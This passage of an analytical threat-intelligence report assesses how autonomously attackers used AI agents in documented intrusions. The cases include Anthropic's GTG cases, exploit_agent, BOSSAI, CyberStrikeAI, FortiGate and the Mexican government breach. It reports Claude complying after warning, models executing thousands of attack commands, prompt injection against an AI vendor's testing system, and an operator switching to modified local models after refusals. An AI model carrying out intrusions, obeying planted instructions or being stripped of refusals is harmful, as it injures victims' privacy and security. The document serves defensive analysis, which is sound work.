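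The speed of the break-ins is better evidence. In one case, an affiliate went from one token stolen from a developer to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An expert might do that in a familiar kind of network, but these operators often didn't understand the systems they were in. This suggests that Claude was supplying the understanding as well as carrying out the commands.

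### Break-ins without an approval step

The GTG-1002 spies approved each break-in before it happened. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal, sometimes left that step out.

This criminal used two systems. In one, the operator wrote a file for each target that set out what to attack. Agents then searched for weaknesses, tested whether the access they had found worked, and moved on to the next target. Anthropic calls this system human-directed. In the other, agents looked for flaws in victims' websites and exploited them in the same run, without supervision. The operator saw only the resulting collection of possible flaws and passwords. Reconnaissance and entry were therefore both unattended, although Anthropic does not report how many websites the agents got into.

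GTG-50020 first targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies, and in one case took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then turned to AI companies, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal obtained credentials from one AI vendor's automated testing system by planting hidden instructions in it, then repeated the technique against ronghly 30 AI companies in about four days, with small changes for each. Every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed. The criminal chose to go after the model, and the agents made it less work to repeat the technique at each company.

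GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist, worked alone and attacked European political parties, news media, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist reached the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, or a third, well above the 10 to 17 percent that SC Media estimated for GTG-1002. But GTG-1002 attacked large technology companies and government agencies, and a small party or think tank is probably much easier to get into, so we can't tell from the two rates whether Claude had improved.

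Anthropic counts this campaign among the most autonomous in its report. Subagents did reconnaissance before and after the activist logged in to a target, and they also read code. But the report describes the activist as actively involved in the break-ins. With Claude's help, the activist developed and debugged an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack succeeded on at least four sites. During another break-in, the activist built a hidden back door on the spot. This seems to be level 2 for gaining entry. The clearest delegation came later, when the activist told agents to work through the search function of a political campaign platform, and they copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

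The activist, who wasn't after money, worked alone with Claude to build a search engine, load it with tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data, and put it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. In that part of the operation, Claude wrote the code and the activist decided how to use it.

### Operators who arrived after the break-in

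GTG-10007 comes closest to an operation that continued while its operators were away. Anthropic places the Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha and identified two of them as computing undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) attributes the operation to those two alone, but Anthropic describes several operators and a team working on different projects in parallel. The case is therefore poor evidence that two students could run such an operation by themselves.

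The group kept three automated systems running. One searched network equipment and security products for zero-days, flaws that the makers don't know about. Agents took the software apart, proposed flaws, wrote programs to exploit them and tried those programs on copies of the products in a laboratory. In one month, one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these proved real, but it says the group confirmed several in a major security product.

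The second system scanned organisations for ways in. The third was a fleet of 13 agents that collected material on a schedule from social media and websites, including US military and government sites. Anthropic gives this as its example of a fleet with no human in the loop. But the agents were gathering publicly accessible pages, so the most clearly unattended part of the operation wasn't an intrusion.

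GTG-10007's operators spent most of their time building these systems and reading the output. They seem to have joined an intrusion once an automated workflow had produced a way in, or once they had access through a weak or stolen password. They then worked alongside Claude as it mapped the network, collected more passwords and copied data. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, approved the entry and then left much of the work inside the network to Claude.

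Anthropic says the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, but it also says the group retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. If both statements are exactly right, agents took citizens' records from a government without an operator's hands-on involvement. That would be the most striking case of unattended theft in the report, and it seems odd that Anthropic would not point it out, so one of the statements is probably loosely worded.

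Constant scanning gave GTG-10007 a very long list of possible targets, but from public information it appears to have had few successes. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes only three from which it took data or whose live systems it reached.

### Which decisions people kept

The first of Anthropic's two caveats about autonomy is that people still choose the targets, make the money and review the results. The five cases support some parts of this claim better than others.

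The evidence that people chose the targets is good for GTG-20006, where a person made each choice, but weaker for GTG-10007. The operators in GTG-10007 gave the scanning system whole sectors to search, and the system used each round's findings to add targets for the next. A person had decided on a kind of organisation, but it seems that nobody had to name a particular one before the system started probing it. The affiliates in GTG-50014 who searched apps for leaked passwords chose to steal, but they had even less choice of victim, since it was whoever had leaked a password.

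Guru and colleagues listed the autonomous selection of targets among the behaviours missing from ATT&CK, but didn't say how often they had seen it.

None of the five cases shows Claude negotiating a ransom or running a sale. The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report had delegated more, because Claude suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. But provider logs are least likely to capture how attackers make money, because criminals can bargain with victims by email and sell data through forums and messaging apps without using Claude. When Anthropic finds no delegation at this stage, people may have done the work themselves, or the delegation may have happened outside its logs.

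The claim about reviewing results is the weakest. In 2025, GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's output for false findings. By 2026, at least three groups had automated some of the checking. GTG-50020's agents tested whether the access in each finding worked. GTG-50029 used subagents to vet findings from different AI models. GTG-10007 told its agents to produce evidence and tested their attack programs in a laboratory.

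These checks remove some of the work that had kept people involved in the operation, but none of them can show whether a stolen file is worth anything. To judge that, the vibe hackers relied largely on Claude's summaries of networks they did not understand themselves. When they reviewed the results, they were reading Claude's account of them.

### Whether autonomy and harm are separate

The second caveat is that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Anthropic cites serious, human-directed compromises as evidence but does not identify them, so readers can't check the claim directly.

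Two thefts by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates allow a rough test. Both began with a break-in at a company that provides software to other businesses. In the first, agents did nearly all the work, and the affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. In the second, Claude seems to have acted more as a helper. It explained the vendor's systems, helped create access tokens and built tools for bulk copying, and the attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations. The breach with less delegation affected many more victims, probably because the second vendor had more customers or separated their data less well. Two thefts can't establish a rule, but they fit Anthropic's caveat, since the severity of each breach depended heavily on whose systems the attackers had entered.

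Autonomy and total harm are connected when there are many victims, because total harm depends on both the severity and the number of breaches, and by Anthropic's own account autonomy raises the number. Autonomy also changes who is worth attacking. For example, a thief who wouldn't spend a week breaking into a small clinic for files worth $400 might do it if the work took two hours, and thousands of similar clinics would become reasonable targets too. Even if none of those breaches were the worst of the year, together they could do more damage than the worst one.

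Anthropic also claims that campaigns of this size would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is plausible for the lone activist but harder to accept for the ShinyHunters affiliates, since the collective was already known for several large data thefts. Anthropic offers no comparison with a similar group working without AI, which would be needed to measure the difference AI made.

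### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic warns that these cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." Reuters reported that, according to Anthropic, humans were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. That description is fair for most of the five groups but probably wrong for ordinary criminals who use Claude.

The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues gives a better idea of the ordinary criminal. Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators detected them. The sample still isn't random, because it leaves out misuse that Anthropic missed and accounts with too little detail to classify. People who asked one harmful question and left are probably underrepresented, which would make the average attacker look more active than they are.

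For each account, Anthropic summarized what the user had done and matched it to techniques in ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

Most of the activity was preparation or concealment. More users wanted help avoiding detection (84.4 percent) than wanted help building attack tools. The later stages of an attack, such as gaining higher access rights, spreading through a network, sending data out and doing damage, together made up only 8.7 percent of all observations. Fewer than 12 users had Claude help with the standard services for controlling other computers remotely, which intruders commonly use to move between machines.

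Even these numbers may overstate what Claude did on victims' systems. About 56 percent of accounts fell under a technique for taking data from a computer, but that could include someone who only asked Claude to write a password-stealing program. ATT&CK describes what happens to the victim's computer, so it doesn't distinguish a model that takes the files itself (level 2) from one that writes a program for a person to use (level 1).

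The users' choice of tool also doesn't show how many ran AI-directed attacks. About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, the version of Claude that can act as an agent, but Claude Code is also convenient for writing malware.

#### The risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They calculated it by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components instead.

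Suppose an analyst rates the dental thief from 0 to 10 on each part, giving 8 for the threat, 7 for Claude's contribution and 0 for impact, because the malware works but no victim is known. Adding the ratings gives 15 out of 30, while multiplying them gives 0. Anthropic wanted such a person to stay visible, which is sensible if the aim is to catch attackers before they strike. As a result, though, a high score does not predict a successful attack. The score also does not measure autonomy, since a user can score highly by getting a lot of help and then doing everything by hand.

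The strongest marker of a dangerous user, according to Guru and colleagues, was asking Claude for help spreading from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The 54 users who did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Stealing stored passwords and planting hidden back doors on web servers were also three to five times more common among the highest-risk users than in the whole group.

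This result is partly a product of how the score is calculated. Spreading through a network is one of the most heavily weighted activities, so users who do it will tend to score higher whatever else they do. Guru and colleagues avoided this circularity for technical skill by removing skill from the score before examining it, but they report no such correction for spreading. The finding is still believable, because someone working inside a real network has a real victim, but the ten-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

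Users' skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the variation (0.28 squared). The number of techniques a user tried had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27. Users of the chat window, the coding agent and the direct programming interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

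GTG-1002 shows why a count of techniques can mislead. It scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the group having Claude link the techniques into one continuous operation. That explanation makes sense, but it rests on a single case, and they did not measure such linking in the other accounts.

#### Change over the year

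The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw requests shift slightly from building tools and writing phishing messages to looking for user accounts inside networks and sending data out automatically.

They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. Finding more of the serious attackers would make the average ban look more serious even if attackers had not changed. Better detection explains the shift in requests less easily, but that shift was slight, and the most common techniques stayed much the same all year.

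The study can't show exactly what share of misuse resembles the five groups' because it doesn't sort accounts by who carried out each step. The 6.5 percent who used Claude to spread through networks are a rough guide at best. Some of them may only have wanted advice, while users outside that 6.5 percent may have let Claude run reconnaissance or break-ins without going on to spread through a network.

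### What OpenAI and Microsoft found

OpenAI's accounts of ordinary misuse look much the same, at least for 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster. It reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams and propaganda as well as hacking.

In the hacking cases, the model assisted the attackers. *Cyber Operation* (OpenAI, 2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop and refine malware, including programs for stealing passwords and controlling a victim's computer remotely. The users of Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned wanted similar help, as well as help with debugging and phishing. None of these descriptions shows the model operating on a victim's system.

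In a third case, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripts, and whose activity overlapped with a China-linked group that the security company Volexity calls UTA0388. This appears to be the group that Volexity had suspected of using language models, based only on its attacks. OpenAI had the conversations with ChatGPT, so the two companies' combined evidence is stronger than either's alone. It suggests that the model helped people who still ran the operation themselves.

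OpenAI also said in October 2025 that it had no evidence that its models gave attackers new abilities. Anthropic says much the same about its own five cases, in which the attackers relied on familiar methods such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment. Neither statement establishes how much of the work the models did.

OpenAI reported little about intrusions in the first half of 2026. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers scams and influence operations. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes an August disruption of romance and investment fraud in Cambodia.

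Sophos says that the people who broke into Mexican government bodies used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI may have seen fewer such cases than Anthropic, or chosen to publish other things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A company that saw only the malware-writing part would reasonably classify the case as assistance.

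Microsoft has a wider view because it can see attacks on its customers as well as misuse of AI. In October 2025, its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) described criminals using AI mainly to write malware faster and produce more convincing fakes. In March 2026, its *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers using AI at every stage of an attack, though most malicious use still consisted of producing text, code or media. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, Microsoft found that people kept control of targets, objectives and deployment, and that criminals were not yet using agents widely. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said a human was typically still in the loop.

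By October 2026, Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report had found that AI let attackers find passwords, spread and take data in minutes instead of days, and that sophisticated attackers' campaigns needed only limited intervention from their operators (Coker 2026, *Microsoft*). The fastest break-ins in Anthropic's report took two to three hours. The two findings are compatible if Microsoft timed single steps and Anthropic timed whole break-ins.

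But in a staff summary of the same report, Microsoft (2026) says that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low, and that most complex intrusions it observed still had "meaningful human direction". This seems slightly at odds with "limited intervention". Both can be true if operators stepped in rarely but made the decisions that shaped the attack, as GTG-1002's operators did. Without a count of those decisions, readers can't tell whether Microsoft means one per victim or fifty.

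The report's main data also end in June 2026, before the extortion campaign JadePuffer became known in July. Microsoft cites JadePuffer as its example of attackers moving to full autonomy.

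## Attack systems found on attackers' own servers

Servers that attackers left open by mistake fill some of the gaps in AI companies' logs, because they can contain work done with several companies' models or with open-weight models. But they often don't include the conversation between the person and the model.

### What the files can show

Suppose the police find the server that the dental thief rented. The attack framework's code is on it and shows how the system works. If nothing in the code makes an agent wait for a reply, the system can run without approval. The server also holds the thief's standing instructions to the agents, which show what the thief wanted, and logs of what the agents did on particular days. A folder of patient files proves that somebody got into a clinic.

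It is harder to establish how the stolen files, the code and the logs are connected. The thief may have copied the patient files by hand a year before building the framework. The code may allow unattended runs that the thief never started. If the thief gave orders from a laptop, the server's logs may contain every step the agents took but none of the thief's orders. And because a failed break-in adds nothing to the folder of stolen files, the police can't use it to work out what share of the system's attempts succeeded.

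### Google's account of exploit_agent

When a software company fixes a flaw, it publishes a patch that customers have to install. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't updated. Specialists call a flaw that already has a patch an n-day, and one that doesn't a zero-day. Turning a patch into a working attack used to take a skilled person some time, and defenders relied on that delay.

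Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) says that attackers increasingly use frameworks of several autonomous agents. Its main example is exploit_agent, the system on the exposed server mentioned earlier. According to Otto, the system's agents continuously compare widely used software before and after each patch, infer which flaw the patch closes, then write and run an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). The system uses both locally hosted models and frontier models (the most capable ones), which mostly run on AI companies' computers. An AI company could therefore have seen some of the requests, but probably not the whole attack.

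Google attributes the system to Russian speakers because its code contains comments in Russian, but has not named a group or a state. The victims' data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

#### How much of the attack ran without a person

Otto writes that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Those are reconnaissance and entry, two of the six stages. The server also held scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder control a web server. Neither Otto nor Matthews reports that the agents ran these scripts by themselves. A person may have used them after the agents got in, or on different victims.

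Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5" on the company's own scale, in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. The same article quotes Google as saying that attackers' systems go from a patch to an attack "all without human involvement". Both can be true if an operator sets up the system and uses its results but does nothing in between. On this report's scale, that is level 4 for reconnaissance and entry, but the level for the other stages remains undetermined.

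People still made several important choices. Someone built the system and decided, directly or through a general rule, which software it should watch. One configuration file has instructions for the user on where to enter API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid AI model. So the builder expected a person to set the system up, and perhaps to share it with others.

A person probably also chose the French websites. A system that attacked every unpatched copy of a popular program would have victims all over the world, so a concentration in one country suggests that someone gave it a list or a filter. This inference is uncertain because the server may have held only part of what the attackers stole.

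One of the scripts erased web shells that rival attackers had installed. Its author evidently expected to break into sites that other criminals had already entered, which suggests the targets were fairly weak. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, likewise said that attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. Neither Otto nor Matthews describes an agent selling the stolen data or using it for extortion.

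#### How well it worked

The data on the server is good evidence that the operators broke into something, but weaker evidence that they used exploit_agent to do it, because the password-guessing scripts could have produced the same data and Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded.

Many attempts appear to fail. Matthews reports that some AI-generated exploits didn't work. Otto also describes a broader example from outside this case. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release of patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Most did nothing, and AI had probably written them.

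An automated system can still be useful when most of its exploits fail, though. If only one in 50 worked, the operator would lose some computing time on the other 49 but little of their own time. As with GTG-1002, the bigger problem would be exposure.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. This increase may be related to AI, but it is not evidence for exploit_agent, which works from flaws that the software's maker has already patched.

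Unit 42 described a hacker whose agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, launched attacks without human intervention. But the hacker's confirmed successes came from manual work, which shows why starting an attack and completing one need separate evidence. If Unit 42 had seen only the agent's design and the results, it could easily have credited the agent with the whole campaign.

### BOSSAI and the operator who didn't want to be bothered

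*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, draws on an unusually complete set of files. It describes a lone operator based in Taiwan who built 12 agents with overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others scanned for flaws and attacked. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites.

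The operator had wanted commercial models to do more of the work. These models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-source models also refused, some with lectures on the law. The operator ended up using local hardware to run models that had been modified not to refuse. The modified models were less capable, and the hardware limited what they could do.

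The operator then gave these weaker models a great deal of freedom and told them not to bother the operator. GTG-1002 had used more capable models but required approval at set points. The BOSSAI agents misread things, made things up and produced more material than one person could handle. The operator saved time on approvals but had to either spend time sorting through the output or leave it unread.

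The agents even made some decisions about targets, passing over potentially lucrative ones, including a Honduran military base, because they judged them to be out of scope. Acronis treats this as an ironic result of too much autonomy. The operator was also using open-source platforms for penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to attack its own systems to find weak spots. Testers have to stay within the systems the client has agreed to, and the agents may have picked up this habit from the platforms. Either way, the operator lost a target because the agents made a decision that the attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly kept for themselves.

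Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and other personal data. The instruction not to bother the operator is good evidence that scanning and testing reached level 4. It is weaker evidence that the breaches did, because an operator can ignore the agents for days and still take over when one finds a way in.

The operator's aim is also unclear. Acronis presumes it was to make money from as many break-ins as possible, but also calls the campaigns espionage. Still, the operator had very likely decided what counted as valuable, since the agents ranked hundreds of organisations by value.

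### Three servers, three divisions of labour

*CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes three campaigns that are useful to compare because one research team studied them all with the same kind of evidence. TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The files on the servers included target lists, results, logs and command histories. TrendAI found no sign that the campaigns shared an operator.

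In the first campaign, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing. It split the work among 44 agents and covered nearly every stage of an intrusion, from reconnaissance and entry to taking data and writing reports. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October 2026, the system tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan.

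Each of the 19 had a report in the same format, with an index of evidence. TrendAI concluded that the platform had produced these reports through a structured process, and that they weren't notes left by an operator. The conclusion is reasonable because the platform was on the server. The matching format alone would be weak evidence, since the operator in the third campaign also had well-established ways of automating work and managing evidence.

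The Hacker News describes the activity against the 19 organisations as "validation", which means checking whether a suspected weakness is real. It doesn't mention any data stolen from them, so CyberStrikeAI is designed for stages of an attack that the reported results don't show it completing. It is also unclear whether a person approved any of the steps, so the campaign could be level 3 or level 4.

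People ran the second campaign, which lasted 24 days in August and September, and used a language model to plan and write tools faster. This campaign is the one with a reported theft. The attackers entered a mapping server that still had its default password and took land and business records, Windows passwords and email data.

The campaign was also partly designed to break into services that run AI models, so that the attackers could use the models heavily and cheaply. Google has found criminals doing something similar through companies' cloud accounts, and Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Running agents around the clock is expensive. The BOSSAI operator's trouble with local hardware suggests that computing power, as well as human attention, can limit how much an attacker delegates.

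In the third case, AI only helped develop the operator's tools and scripts. The experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October, mostly against network equipment that organisations had left reachable from the internet. The lists of possible targets also included organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia. The operator therefore covered more countries with ordinary automation than the 44 agents are known to have covered, though over a much longer period.

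TrendAI concludes that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The default password on the mapping server is a good example, because an attacker could have guessed it without an agent.

### Counting agents

Acronis presents the 12 agents as the new feature of BOSSAI, and The Hacker News put CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents in its headline. These numbers describe how the work was divided, not how autonomous each system was. Several agents can be the same model with different instructions, so a programmer can turn one agent into ten without changing what a person has to approve.

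If the dental thief assigns an agent to each of 44 clinics and every agent waits for permission before it logs in, the attack is level 3. If the thief leaves a single agent to work through the clinics over a weekend, the attack is level 4. The level 3 attack may well be faster, because 44 agents can search at the same time, even though the thief keeps more control.

Not all agents carry out attacks, either. Some of BOSSAI's 12 looked after the infrastructure, and the 13 agents that GTG-10007 ran on a schedule collected public web pages. Listing the points at which a system stops for a person, and what it does if nobody answers, would be more informative than counting its agents, so the instruction not to bother the operator is much better evidence of BOSSAI's autonomy than the number of agents it had.

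### The FortiGate campaign

An earlier case shows how far an attacker could get using AI with almost no autonomy. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, at a rate of about 15 devices a day.

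During routine work, Amazon's analysts came across a server that held the attacker's tools, AI-written attack plans, the victims' firewall settings, source code and the attacker's notes. The attacker used software to search the internet for exposed firewall login pages and try commonly reused passwords on them. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it.

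The attacker used at least two companies' models to write tools, plan attacks and generate commands. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. In Amazon's account, a person then carried out the plans or ran the scripts. This is level 1, assistance. Ordinary scanning software accounts for the huge number of devices. The Hacker News reports that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI in an earlier campaign against FortiGate devices, but Amazon's account doesn't name that tool.

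Amazon recognised AI-written code partly by its style, such as comments that merely repeated a function's name and a lot of effort spent on formatting. Such clues help identify who wrote a program, but not who decided to run it or against whom.

The attacker's notes are especially valuable because they record failures, which stolen data can't show. Inside several organisations, the attacker obtained the complete database of staff passwords and tried to reach the backup servers, as criminals often do before locking a victim's files for ransom. Amazon did not report that any ransomware followed. The attacker mostly failed when trying anything beyond the simplest methods, and moved on to easier victims. The notes describe the most important systems at one breached organisation as "well-protected".

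According to Amazon, the models' commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the plan. An agent is supposed to adapt by reading the error message and trying something else, so the attacker's lack of skill is poor evidence of how an agent would have done in the same networks. But an agent wouldn't necessarily have got much further. According to the notes, many of the attempts failed because software was patched or ports were closed, and an agent can't reopen a closed port by adapting to an error message.

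### The theft of Mexican government data

In a campaign that overlapped with the FortiGate one, the attacker let a model act directly on the victims' systems. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered material that included the attacker's instructions to Claude, so the evidence has some of the strengths of provider logs. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported in February that an unknown person had asked Claude, in Spanish, to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft.

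Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press account in which Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. That makes the campaign at least level 2.

Gambit delayed its full report until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit found that one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The models helped with reconnaissance, running commands, writing exploits and analysing the data. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) adds that the attacker combined AI-assisted automation with manual techniques, took over hundreds of internal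 systems and stole 150 gigabytes of data.

Those 150 gigabytes contained 195 million records of citizens. That figure is a better measure of the databases' size than of the number of victims, because Mexico has only about 130 million people. It must include multiple records for some of them, or records of people who have died or moved away.

ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Claude Code accounted for about 75 percent of the remote commands. This figure is more precise than Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent for GTG-1002 because investigators can count commands. But it is still a share of actions, and measuring how much the attacker delegated would also require knowing how many commands typically followed each instruction.

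Reports differ on how many agencies were affected. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reported at least ten in March, including a financial institution, while Gambit's April report lists nine. It is normal for such counts to change as an investigation continues.

The Mexican authorities' denial is more serious. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, notes the denial but classifies the breach as real. This classification adds little evidence, because the entry's explanation is marked as AI-generated. Anthropic's response is better evidence. The company investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which supports the claim that somebody was misusing Claude in this way but doesn't independently confirm how many records the attacker took.

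### Autonomy and confirmed results

The levels in the table are inferences from the published accounts. "By design" means the evidence comes mainly from how the system was built.

| Case | Operators | Stages delegated | Highest level shown | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Number unknown | Reconnaissance, entry | 4, by design | Victims' data on the server, number of break-ins undisclosed |
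| BOSSAI | 1 | Reconnaissance, attempts at entry, some choice of targets | 4 for scanning and testing | Breaches at universities and emergency services providers, with data theft |
| CyberStrikeAI | Number unclear | Reconnaissance to taking data, by design | 3 or 4 | Tests on at least 19 organisations, no theft reported |
| TrendAI's second case | Number unclear | None, AI helped with planning and tools | 1 | Theft from a mapping server |
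| TrendAI's third case | Apparently 1 | None, AI helped write tools | 1 | At least six campaigns, break-ins not counted |
| FortiGate | 1 or very few | None, AI helped with plans, tools and commands | 1 | More than 600 devices, password databases of several organisations |
| Mexican government | 1 | Parts of reconnaissance, entry and taking data | 2 | Nine agencies and 195 million records, according to Gambit |

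The biggest confirmed results come from levels 1 and 2. This fits Anthropic's view that autonomy and harm are separate, and the evidence is of a different kind and from different investigators. It doesn't show that more autonomous systems are less dangerous, because the cases differed in both time and targets. The Mexican attacker had about seven weeks, while TrendAI published its findings on CyberStrikeAI in the same month as the activity. The targets also differed enormously, since one tax authority can hold more records than thousands of small websites.

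Exposed servers are also a skewed sample. Amazon rated the FortiGate attacker's skill as low to medium and their security as inadequate, and those two weaknesses probably often go together. Experienced attackers sometimes leave servers open too, as TrendAI's third operator did, but this evidence misses attackers who protect their servers as carefully as GTG-1002 hid its access to Claude. Those attackers may have better attack systems than the ones found on exposed servers. They may also supervise them more closely, since a spy who is that careful with a server is unlikely to leave an agent unsupervised inside a foreign ministry's network.

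## What investigators found in victims' networks

Exposed servers mostly reveal attackers who were careless with them, but breached networks also hold traces of careful attackers. Investigators can examine those traces only if somebody notices the break-in and calls them in. They can see what happened on the victim's machines, but they have to infer who or what was choosing the steps.

Suppose the dental chain calls in an investigator on Monday morning. On the servers, the investigator finds a timestamped log of the weekend's commands, logins and outside connections, and some unfamiliar files in a temporary folder, but no record of what the thief asked the AI to do.

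### Signs of an agent

Investigators usually notice the speed of the commands first. A person needs at least several seconds to read the result of one command and type the next, while a script doesn't have to read anything and can run hundreds of commands in that time. Very high speed therefore rules out a person at a keyboard but not a script. A gap of a second or two between commands is slightly better evidence of a model reading each result, although a script waiting for a slow server would produce the same gap.

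The investigator might also find that someone was copying one clinic's appointment book while trying passwords at a second clinic and setting up a hidden connection at a third. An attack framework with several agents works this way, but so do three people working together, or one person running three scripts at once. Parallel work is better evidence of agents if a discovery at one clinic changes what happens at another within seconds, because people would need time to tell each other, though scripts that share a list of working passwords could react just as quickly.

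How the intruder handles errors is more informative. If the intruder corrects a faulty command and tries again, a person or an AI has understood the error message. A skilled person could do that, but not in two seconds. To attribute the activity to an AI, an investigator needs to find both adaptation, which suggests the intruder isn't a script, and speed, which suggests it isn't a person, in the same stretch of activity. The investigator could still be wrong, because a tool that tries five known methods in a fixed order can look as though it is learning from the first four failures.

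Files that an intruder leaves behind can be the best evidence. Attack frameworks often use plain text files to instruct agents and pass findings between them. An instruction file shows what the attacker wanted, which a list of commands doesn't. But the victim's own programmers may use AI coding assistants that keep similar files, so investigators first have to show that the intruder put the files there. Explanatory comments in a script are weaker evidence. They suggest that a model wrote the script, but a person may have run it, as happened in the FortiGate campaign.

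The new tools also make noise, such as floods of failed logins and repeated scans. But beginners do too, and a ransom gang in a hurry may not try to avoid detection. Relying on noise to identify AI agents also skews the sample towards those that behave least like people, because investigators recognise them most easily.

### The six-hour credential campaign

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated a case in which instructions to the agents are central. Google Threat Intelligence Group published it that September in *From Prompting to Autonomy*. A criminal, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The criminal then planned, built and ran a campaign that took thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours.

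The criminal supplied both the goal and the framework, which SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes as an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions for the agents, and playbooks for scanning and collecting credentials. The criminal also provided access to the first victim, which was valuable because the campaign's traffic then came from that victim's addresses and looked legitimate.

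The agents did the rest of the scanning and collecting. CyberInsider reports that they managed the scans and resolved errors. They also changed their network addresses without an operator. That puts these stages at or near level 4, unattended operation. The first break-in happened before the framework existed, so a person presumably did it, with or without a model's help. SiliconANGLE doesn't describe agents using or selling the credentials.

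It is less clear who chose the other victims. In a mass scan, the attacker picks a kind of weakness, and whoever has it becomes a victim. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did this when they searched apps for leaked passwords.

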